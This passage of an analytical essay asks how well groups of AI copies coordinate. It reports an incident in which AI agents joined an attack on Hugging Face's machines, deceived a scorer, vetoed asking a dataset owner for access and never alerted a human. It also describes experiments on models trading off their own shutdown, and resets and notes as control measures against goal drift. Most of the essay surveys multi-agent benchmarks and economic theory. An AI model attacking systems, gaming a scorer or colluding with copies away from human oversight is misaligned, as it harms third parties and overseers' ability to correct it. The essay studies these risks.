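The agents' stated motives were also mixed. An AI classifier labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as partly motivated by a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as partly motivated by a wish to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

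Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided steps that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access, but a fourth vetoed this as a form of manipulation, and the third obeyed. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and one disregarded this because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

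The transcripts come only from agents that used the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had started, so the figure of over 90% joining the attack describes agents that had already chosen to work together, not copies of the model in general. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught those agents making errors and worry that their summaries exaggerate how well the agents on the board coordinated. The transcripts also cover only a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and OpenAI removed some details before publication.

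### Continuation or fork

Perrault and Wilder argue that the public evidence can't show why the agents helped each other. The agents may have had instrumental reasons, such as expecting help in return or sharing a goal that others could advance. They may have cared about other agents' success for its own sake. Or a copy may draw no sharp line between itself and others like it. The motive would matter in new situations. A copy that cares about its group should keep helping when its partner's reward comes at its own expense, while one that helped only because their goals coincided should stop.

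Another possible explanation is that models learn to follow instructions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. This would fit with one agent writing "We should obey collective" before a risky experiment.

Perrault and Wilder put three models into a simulated economy to separate some of these motives. Each instance earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep. An instance whose balance fell below zero would be shut down permanently. The models repeatedly chose between packages of tasks and credits for themselves and another model, which was described in different ways. Some descriptions called it a "continuation" of the current instance, with a copy of everything in its context, while others called it a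 "fork" but were otherwise identical. Helping a fork and helping a continuation should bring the same practical benefits, so if a model treats them differently, its choices must depend on something else.

GPT-5.6 Sol did treat a continuation differently from a fork. It usually accepted its own shutdown if this earned its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It would also often let its continuation be shut down in return for 100 extra credits for itself. It acted as though the two shared their credits and it didn't matter which of them survived to use them. We would expect this of copies that regard themselves as one agent, but changing the word "continuation" to "fork" removed the effect, and a company that starts a thousand copies could use either word to describe them.

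When only credits were at stake, however, Sol valued a credit for a continuation, a fork or a different model with similar goals as highly as one for itself. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires less concern than that. Suppose each player gives the other's payoff a weight of w, where 1 means as much as its own. If the other player helps, helping is worth 3 + 3w and shirking is worth 5, so helping is better when w is above 2/3. If the other shirks, helping is worth 5w and shirking is worth 1 + w, so helping is better when w is above 1/4. Players who give each other a weight above 2/3 will therefore help whatever they expect the other to do.

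Sol's generosity also depended on the circumstances. It gave more to other models when the researchers said that future partners would see its choices, which suggests a concern for its reputation. In a third setting, they told Sol that they would repeat the evaluation many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. Sol became much more selfish, although a model that reasons about its copies might cooperate with them here because it can predict that they will do the same. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, behaved much like Sol but showed some concern about shutting down any partner.

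Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own and accepted its own shutdown so that others could continue, even if they had different weights. The main exception was a model that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games. Fable's cooperation with copies therefore didn't come from a special loyalty to them. It favoured its own continuation and fork over other models only in the repeated evaluation. It was also the only one of the three models that seemed to reason about what its copies would do.

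Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter these results dramatically. The credits were fictional, and some models' answers mentioned that the situation was artificial, including 19% of GLM's answers in the basic setting. The experiment also doesn't directly explain the Hugging Face attack, because the research model that led it, which OpenAI has deactivated, wasn't one of the three tested.

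The experiment suggests some caution about inferring an agent's motives from its written reasoning. GLM's full reasoning mentioned most, but not all, of the considerations that had changed its choices. The summaries available for Sol often left such considerations out. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' full reasoning, which is better evidence than a summary, but it too may have left out some of the agents' motives.

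### What a reset removes

Shulman's resets were meant to keep copies loyal, but they deal only with aims that a copy picks up while it works. The three agents rewriting the program received their conflicting aims at the start, and fresh copies with the same instructions would have had them too. Resets might even have prolonged the fight. The agents began by assuming the worst about each other, and those that made peace did so because they learned during the run that this assumption was wrong. Resetting them every half hour would have erased what they had learned.

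A reset also restores any fault in the original model. On 6 July, two days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI replaced the system in which earlier agents had left each other messages with a fresh copy, which the company says erased everything they had written. It approved new test runs on 7 July, and by the next afternoon new agents were exchanging messages again. They hadn't learned to do this from the old messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. If so, every fresh copy of the model would have started with that behaviour.

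When drift is the main danger, frequent resets limit it, but each reset loses the time the copy needs to relearn its job. Suppose, as an invented example, that a copy takes five hours to learn a job, then works at full output, and has a 0.1% chance each hour of its aims changing for the worse.

| Hours between resets | Share of time at full output | Chance that aims have changed by the reset |
|---|---|---|
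| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 18% |

Resetting every 50 hours looks like a reasonable compromise here, unless the job takes much longer than that to learn. If it takes 500 hours, a copy reset every 50 hours never gets to do it properly. With 1,000 hours between resets, a copy would spend half its time learning, and the chance that its aims had changed by the next reset would be 63%.

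The operator could save a new state after the first 500 hours and start later copies from there, as Shulman allowed, so the group would have to do that learning only once. However, there is a 39% chance that the saved copy's aims have changed by that point, and every later copy would inherit the change. The operator would have to examine the saved copy again before copying it. Resets therefore lose little progress on work that a copy can pick up in an afternoon, but for long research projects they are only as reliable as that examination.

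Written notes are another way to keep what a copy has learned. During the incident, some agents lost part of their memory when their software environments reset without warning, and agents began to back up their notes on the message board. One found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. But notes can pass on goals as well as facts. When the board's founder sent its notes to its successor, the successor also took over the project of deceiving the scorer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, quotes the company as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the incident's causes.

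People can read notes, unlike changes to weights, so an operator could in principle check them before giving them to a fresh copy. Checking the notes of a group this size would be a great deal of work. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to make sense of less than a week of messages and the transcripts behind them, and they still had to trust AI agents with most of the reading.

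## How well do large groups of copies work together today?

Even if every copy in a group wanted the same thing, a bigger group would be harder to run. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had coordinators, owners and vetoes within days, but some still overwrote each other's work. In tests published since late 2025, a group's performance has depended mostly on how independently its agents could work. Groups do well when they can split a job into separate pieces and badly when the pieces have to fit together.

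### Why size causes trouble

A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible communication channels, one for each pair. In a hierarchy, everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, so n − 1 links are enough to connect the group.

| Members | Channels if everyone can talk to everyone | Links in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

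The middle column is an upper limit because most pairs in a large group never exchange a message, as Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. But nobody knows beforehand which pairs will need to communicate.

A hierarchy reduces the number of links by having managers filter what passes through them. If every manager has ten subordinates, two workers in a group of about a thousand can be six links apart, with five managers between them who each decide what to pass on. Putting all the workers under one coordinator shortens the path to two links, but the coordinator has 999 reports to read.

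Some tasks also have to wait for others. If a fraction s of a job can only happen in sequence, n workers can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one worker, a result known in computing as Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the job is sequential, ten copies are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can be more than ten times as fast. Common aims don't change this.

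Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, the classic case against large software teams, argues that adding people to a late software project can make it later. Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running on one model, that built web applications such as a shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. Beyond that, total token use grew faster than the team, so going from 8 agents to 16 more than doubled it. This doesn't make eight the most productive size, because tokens per agent would keep falling if a larger team simply divided a fixed amount of work. This part of the study measured only token use, not the quality of the applications.

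Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement that Brooks had recommended for people, a "surgical team" of specialists around one coordinator. It matched the quality of other ways of organising agents and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Searching for security flaws is an easy job to share, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's search. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own computers and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each one was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the code. The figures below are for Mythos Preview.

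| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found nearly 13 times as many flaws, but they used four times as many tokens. They could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The remaining gap between 5 and 3.2 could easily be chance, because it depends on that rough estimate of half and on only 21 finds.

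Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the agents' freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. They may have benefited more from that freedom because they could tell each other where to look, but Anthropic compared only these two methods. A third group that could choose where to search but had no forum would have shown how much the coordination added.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Half of the coordinating agents' finds were in places the independent agents weren't searching, so those couldn't overlap. In the core code, the coordinating agents followed their own leads, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, while the independent agents kept to their assigned sections. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the independent search would have added less to the coordinated search than the coordinated search would have added to it.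 The coordinating agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, so the independent search would have added only nine.

The group found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout its long run. This suggests that the agents did not keep getting in each other's way or all run out of the same ideas, since either would have slowed them down. The model also mattered a great deal, and a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

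### Ten to eighty agents and one game

The agents depended on each other much more in Anthropic's other test. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. In a game like this, the shops have to sell the same weapons that the combat system uses. Each agent again had its own computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository.

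Anthropic measured how well the agents worked together in two ways. The first was the merge rate, the proportion of pull requests that were merged. A pull request is a proposed batch of edits to the shared program, and the edits take effect only when somebody merges them into the main version. The second was code sharing, the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, averaged over the files an agent worked on, with more weight on those it mostly wrote itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length, others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

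Neither number means much alone, because agents can merge all their work if they never edit the same files, but may merge almost none of it if they all edit the same ones.

Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their edits often conflicted and were then abandoned. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Both models' merge rates fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of what they proposed, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. It was the newest model in the test but not the most capable, so working together seems to be partly separate from general capability and something training can improve.

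All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, their interfaces made no sense, and they were extremely hard to learn. A high merge rate therefore doesn't show that anyone would want the result.

Anthropic also varied the instructions, but this made little difference. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form (such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing), and in others made one agent the chief executive, which assigned work to the rest. Anthropic blames the poor games on the models' poor taste, and a chief executive that is a copy of its staff has no better idea than they do of what makes a game fun. Appointing one settles who decides, but that agent still has no easy way to follow what 79 others are doing.

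Anthropic didn't give either job to a human team, so the tests can't show whether 80 people would have done better. Eighty strangers with 12 hours and no manager might also have made a bad game.

### Why two agents can do worse than one

Merge rates show that agents clash but not why. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at pairs of agents. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. The agents work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their combined changes pass the tests for both features.

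Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of that fall would happen even without coordination problems, assuming each extra agent brought another feature, as in the main test. If each agent had an independent 83% chance of getting its part right, two agents would both succeed 69% of the time, three would all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The real groups did clearly worse, so each extra agent also seems to have made the others' work harder.

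The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. These messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't make the pairs significantly more successful. Pairs that began by stating a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the rest, and mentioning exact line numbers also helped. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines perfectly but never discussed which values their code would pass to each other.

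Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts to find the cause. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as though it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change as finished when it was missing. The remaining 26% were ordinary communication failures, such as an unanswered question. Two copies of one model can therefore understand a message equally well and still not act on it.

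They contrast this with human teams, where they say extra members usually raise productivity. But their figures compare only AI agents, and Brooks wrote a well-known book about cases where adding people lowers productivity.

Similar conflicts occur outside the laboratory. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examines real projects on the largest code-sharing site, where most agents working in parallel are instances of the same agent. Changes by such instances conflicted 19.8% of the time. About 42% of the signs of conflict involved whole files, such as when one instance deleted a file that another was editing.

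Better tools can prevent many of these clashes. Sarkar (2026) built a shared log in which agents record who is working on what, and tested it in *Before the Pull Request*. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. The log is the shared list that solves the divergence game, and it needs no change to the model. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that detects a conflict as soon as an agent tries to write a change, while the agent still remembers the reason for the change. With this system and Sonnet 4.6, each percentage point of the score cost 5 or 6 dollars for both small and large teams. For simple programs, the system used only two agents even when more were allowed.

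These tools deal best with clashes over files and assignments. Copies can see from a log that copy 7 is writing the shop, but not that copies 7 and 8 assume different prices for a sword, unless one of them writes its price down.

### One agent against several on the same budget

A team of four agents that beats one agent may have won only because it did four times as much thinking, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets out a strict way to do this. The single agent can use the whole budget in one run, while the team's members must share it, and their messages to each other count toward the total.

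*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, using a single agent and four types of team. In one type, the agents worked separately and their results were combined. In the other three, the agents answered to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Single agents got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. The table shows average success rates.

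| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Working together lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and types of team. But the results varied widely, including a gain of 81% in financial analysis and a loss of 70% in Minecraft, both relative to a single agent.

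The difference comes from how the work divides. To assess a company, one agent can read the news, another the official filings and a third the reports on its operations, and a coordinator can then put the findings together. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft, in that order. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the crafting needed doing, and the other two jobs were overhead.

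Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from a statistical model that explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and two of the six benchmarks used just 20 tasks per set-up. If it holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, and teams will be worth using mainly on harder ones.

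By the study's estimate, the teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, so a comparison with equal token budgets would probably have favoured the single agent more.

Other teams of researchers have since equalised the tokens themselves. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used questions that require several facts in turn, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. With the same number of tokens for thinking, one agent did at least as well as the teams. They explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If X is everything an agent has read, Y is the right answer and M is a message the agent writes from X, then

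I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't tell a colleague more about the answer than the agent's own reading already contained, and it usually tells less. This is a good reason not to pass work around needlessly. It doesn't apply to a job with too much material for one agent to read, where the alternative to a short message is no information at all.

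Debate between agents has done no better. *PACE* (2026) surveys recent comparisons, including one of 5,500 runs with 23 models in which debating agents often tied with or lost to a simple majority vote when both could write the same amount. In another, groups that talked until they agreed used two to three times as many tokens as a single agent that checked its own work, but were no more accurate.

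One exception is an artificial market called Economy of Minds, in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that groups of weaker agents gradually specialised and outperformed a stronger system working alone in several tasks. The agents' experiences made them different from each other, so the result is evidence that a group can benefit from learning to divide its work, not that its members benefit from being alike.

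Most of these controlled comparisons involve very small groups. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to four, and *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) is limited by design to two, the smallest number that can conflict. Nobody has run an equal-budget test with a thousand copies, the size that matters for claims about a hive mind.

Comparisons at an equal token budget also ignore the main reason to use many copies, which is to save time. Suppose a job takes one agent 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Fifty agents that waste half their effort on coordination would need 2,000 hours of work in total, so they would finish in 40 hours. They would use twice as many tokens but be 25 times as fast. That is a good trade if computing is cheap and the deadline is close, provided the job can be split fifty ways.

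### How many agents can agree without a leader?

A large group also needs conventions that nobody specified beforehand. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how many agents can agree on a convention without a leader. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Half the agents started with one meaningless option, such as "k", and the other half with another, such as "z". The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and nobody told them to agree.

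Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group has the first option, so m is 0.2. With β at 0, the next agent chooses at random. With β at 1, it chooses the first option with a probability of 60%, which merely preserves the lead. With β at 3.5, the probability is 80%, so the lead grows quickly.

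A growing lead for one option does not guarantee full agreement, because an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β) even when everyone else has chosen the first. In a group of N agents, roughly N × e^(−2β) will therefore pick the other option at any time, and this is below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. A group of 30 needs a β of about 1.7, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. But β tends to fall as groups grow, so for most models there is a group size above which β is too low. Beyond that size, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially.

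The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, but GPT-4o's was less than a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, even though GPT-4o is slightly newer than the version of GPT-4 Turbo tested. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the numbers are out of date. Today's models may well have much higher limits, but the study didn't test them.

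De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 300 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. But the experiment included no people, and maintaining 200 relationships is a very different task from reading a list of votes. A thousand people who could see a running total might also agree quickly.

This experiment had no right answer, so it tested whether the agents could agree, not whether they could agree on the right choice. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already do complex work together. The same tendency to follow the majority would spread a bad choice just as well. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that in the team's follow-up study, groups agreed completely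 on a wrong decision, although each agent behaved well individually.

A group can settle on something its members wouldn't choose alone. City St George's, a university in London, describes experiments in which groups of agents converged on one of two words. Llama agents asked individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay", so testing one copy, or even five, would not have predicted what a larger group would do. The group size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

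### A game that people have played too

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of agents with groups of people in a game where each player picks a number and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk, but after each round they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. The human results come from an earlier experiment with groups of 2 to 17 people.

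The table shows how many rounds the groups needed, out of a maximum of 15, when they were told the size of the error and the models could reason before answering.

| Group size | People | Copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 | Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Both people and copies did worse in larger groups. The better model roughly kept up with people, and it was faster in small groups that were told only "too high" or "too low". Gemini's large groups never found the answer. Both models are well behind today's best. In the smallest games, groups that mixed several models did worse than copies, needing 13.8 rounds when they knew the size of the error, so being alike helped somewhat.

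The copies' main problem was overreaction. If the total is 30 too low and three players each add 30, it ends up 60 too high. On average, the AI groups changed their total by 1.39 times the error, while people changed theirs by 0.77 times. With an error of 100, the AI groups would overshoot by 39 and people would fall short by 23. People also improved by about half a round or more with each game, while most models hardly improved.

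In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game when they knew the size of the error, which left the others with fewer changes to allow for. No AI player ever did this. Maini and colleagues trained another model to keep its number more often, but an operator could get the same effect by numbering the copies and letting only copy 1 change its number. A group of seventeen would then win in the second round if the rules allowed copy 1 a large enough range.

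## Is coordination what limits getting things done?

Better training and tools might not make the copies much more effective, even if they removed all of these losses and a thousand copies never overwrote each other's work, failed to share a useful fact or overshot a target. The copies would still have to find out what is true, choose a good plan, obtain materials and wait for physical processes to finish. Copies developing a vaccine could all agree on a dose and still be wrong, in which case good coordination would help them give the wrong dose to more people. They would still have to wait months to learn whether the vaccine protects anyone.

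A hive mind can therefore win through coordination only to the extent that poor coordination is what holds its rivals back.

### What free coordination could save

Let c be the fraction of its effort that a group spends on coordinating, which includes meetings, briefings, waiting for approval and redoing work that didn't fit. If output is proportional to the effort that remains, a group with total effort E produces k(1 − c)E, where k is the output from one unit of productive effort. With free coordination, all of E would go into production and the group would produce kE. Its output would therefore rise by a factor of at most

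kE / [k(1 − c)E] = 1 / (1 − c).

| Share of effort spent on coordinating | Largest possible gain from free coordination |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

*What fully automated firms will look like* says Google has 30,000 middle managers and 200,000 employees, which allows a very rough estimate of the share of effort spent on coordination. If those managers did nothing but coordinate and nobody else coordinated, the share would be 15%, and effortless coordination would raise output by at most 18%. The real share is probably higher, since engineers go to meetings too. But managers also decide which products to build, and copies would still have to do that. For effortless coordination to make Google ten times as productive, its staff would have to be spending nine-tenths of their effort on coordination now.

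Limits other than coordination can also slow a project. Suppose a company needs 100 weeks to develop a new train brake. Coordination takes 30 weeks, design work that many people could share takes another 30, and physical tests that nobody can speed up take the remaining 40.

| | Coordination | Divisible work | Physical tests | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 weeks | 1 |
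| Free coordination | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 weeks | 1.43 times |
| Unlimited copies | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 weeks | 1.43 times |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 weeks | 2.5 times |

The third row is generous because it assumes that unlimited copies would need no more coordination than the original team. The table also shows that coordination matters more once labour is plentiful. Free coordination alone makes the project 1.43 times as fast. If unlimited copies have already eliminated the 30 weeks of design work, free coordination cuts the time from 70 weeks to 40, making the project 1.75 times as fast.

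After that, only the tests are left. If the 40 weeks consist of ten four-week tests of different designs, the company could buy ten test rigs, run all the tests at once and finish in four weeks, but it couldn't use the result of one test to improve the next design. If the 40 weeks are a single test of how the brake wears, more rigs won't help. A cleverer designer might need fewer tests, but that would be an advantage in intelligence, not coordination, and one brilliant engineer could have it too.

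### Hayek's scattered facts

The brake company knows what it is trying to make, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the hard part of running an economy is finding out what is worth doing. He was answering economists who thought a central board with enough information could plan production for a whole country.

Hayek granted that if one mind had all the facts about available resources and people's wants, working out the best plan would be a matter of logic. But those facts are scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances, such as an idle machine, surplus stock, or a ship about to sail half empty, and they change from day to day. Statistics don't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.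 Hayek concluded that a central planning board must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person then needs to know how his decision fits in with everyone else's, and he can learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone somewhere in the world finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

Hayek's argument would apply even if everyone were unselfish and shared the same aims, because a planning board would still not know about the half-empty ship until somebody told it. Merged copies might solve this problem. If a copy worked in every port and they all synchronised once an hour, the board could have the original record of every cargo and wouldn't need statistics. It would still have to pick out the few records that mattered from a huge number, and a copy in a port would have to notice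 that the half-empty hold was worth recording.

Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the data could not rework its whole plan every time something changed. It would have to give each scarce resource a number for its importance and adjust those numbers one at a time. A hive mind might well set internal prices in this way, for tin or computing time, and let its copies respond to them. It would then work rather like a market whose members all wanted the same thing.

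### When headquarters can decide for everyone

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical model of a headquarters and its café managers. They first assume that a manager can't pass on her knowledge of her neighbourhood, so her café is worth nothing to headquarters without her. If headquarters owns the café, this weakens her incentive to learn about her customers without strengthening headquarters' own incentive. The firm therefore does better if she owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion.

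If AI can turn what she knows into data, headquarters can take over the knowledge along with the café, and central ownership becomes attractive again whenever the cafés gain enough from joint direction. But headquarters must also be able to process all that data. Suppose there are N identical cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them. As before, λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that value she could realise alone. Central ownership is sure to be better when

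λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only 20 of them needs a λ of about 6, meaning joint direction would have to make the managers' effort about six times as valuable. If it can handle all 100, a λ of just over 1.2 is enough. AI that processes more information could therefore make central control the better choice even if the cafés stayed the same.

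As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, after which central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers in the United States now have over 40% of the market, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. This fits the theory, but most of the change came before modern AI, and large chains had other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, for example when a situation is too rare to produce much data. They add that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, when a quick response matters most.

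Since ownership wouldn't affect how hard loyal copies worked, they could leave each decision to whichever copy had the best information. This benefit of common aims would be largest where local knowledge is hard to pass on. However, the copies would still have to acquire that knowledge. For example, a copy working in a café would have to get to know the neighbourhood.

### Why a planner needs an outside test

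Hayek's opponents lacked the computing power to plan an economy, but this is much less of an obstacle now. In his essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen points out that companies already use software to solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as where to send a fleet of cars or which machine in a data centre should run which job. He thinks that however much computing power a planner has, it can still only improve what it measures, and it may be measuring the wrong thing.

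Branwen describes firms as having two levels of learning. Inside the firm, managers and software plan quickly and learn a lot from little data, but they can be badly wrong. Outside it, bankruptcy removes firms that lose money for too long. This test is slow and wasteful, but it doesn't depend on what anyone in the firm believes.

Success or failure alone gives an organization very little information about its decisions. Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its staff make millions or billions of decisions over many years and then get a single bit of information, which doesn't tell them whether the cause was the wrong accountant, too little research or a war abroad. The only general solution he sees is to let many firms try different things, as in evolution, and see which kinds of decision are more common among the survivors.

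Suppose, for example, that 10% of firms with one hiring policy fail within five years, compared with 15% of firms with another. A study would have to follow nearly 1,400 firms for five years, about 700 with each policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Patel, who accepts Branwen's argument, suggests that a fully automated firm could run a kind of evolution among its own departments by giving more money and computing power to those that do well. A group of copies could set up 1,400 departments that differ only in how they hire, which people can't do, and the results would be much clearer than a comparison of firms that differ in many ways. The group would therefore need fewer departments, though it would still have to wait for the failures to happen. The departments would also have to sell to real customers, because if they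 all sold to each other at prices set by headquarters, their results would only reflect how well they satisfied headquarters.

A hive mind that took over a whole market would get less warning of its mistakes, because its customers would have nowhere else to go and it could stay profitable while getting worse. Copies that shared those mistakes would be unlikely to object. In politics and war, a plan may be tested only once, and a flawed one can satisfy every copy on a general's staff for ten years before an enemy exposes the flaw.

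### Skills that come only from practice

Reed (2026) makes a similar argument about skill in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He disputes the idea that AI systems that automate AI research will soon become superhuman at everything else. He argues that a data centre full of geniuses, cut off from the economy, would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a very large company, because nobody gets good at solving problems without real ones to work on.

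Reed explains why programming is an exception. Programs are text, and the internet is full of them, so a model that learns to predict that text is trained on the job itself. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doesn't think models that learn more from less data would solve this, because for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.

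Simulation doesn't get round the problem, because the people or AIs who build a simulator have to know what success looks like. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a similar case in science, in which an AI agent wrote a program that passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising the agent noticed that one of the calculations made no physical sense.

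Reed's other objection to simulation, which comes from Hayek, is that there is often no fact about what customers want until they choose, so nobody can collect that information beforehand, however intelligent they are. He compares this to a twelve-hour board game in which the other players wreck, within minutes, a strategy he spent weeks planning.

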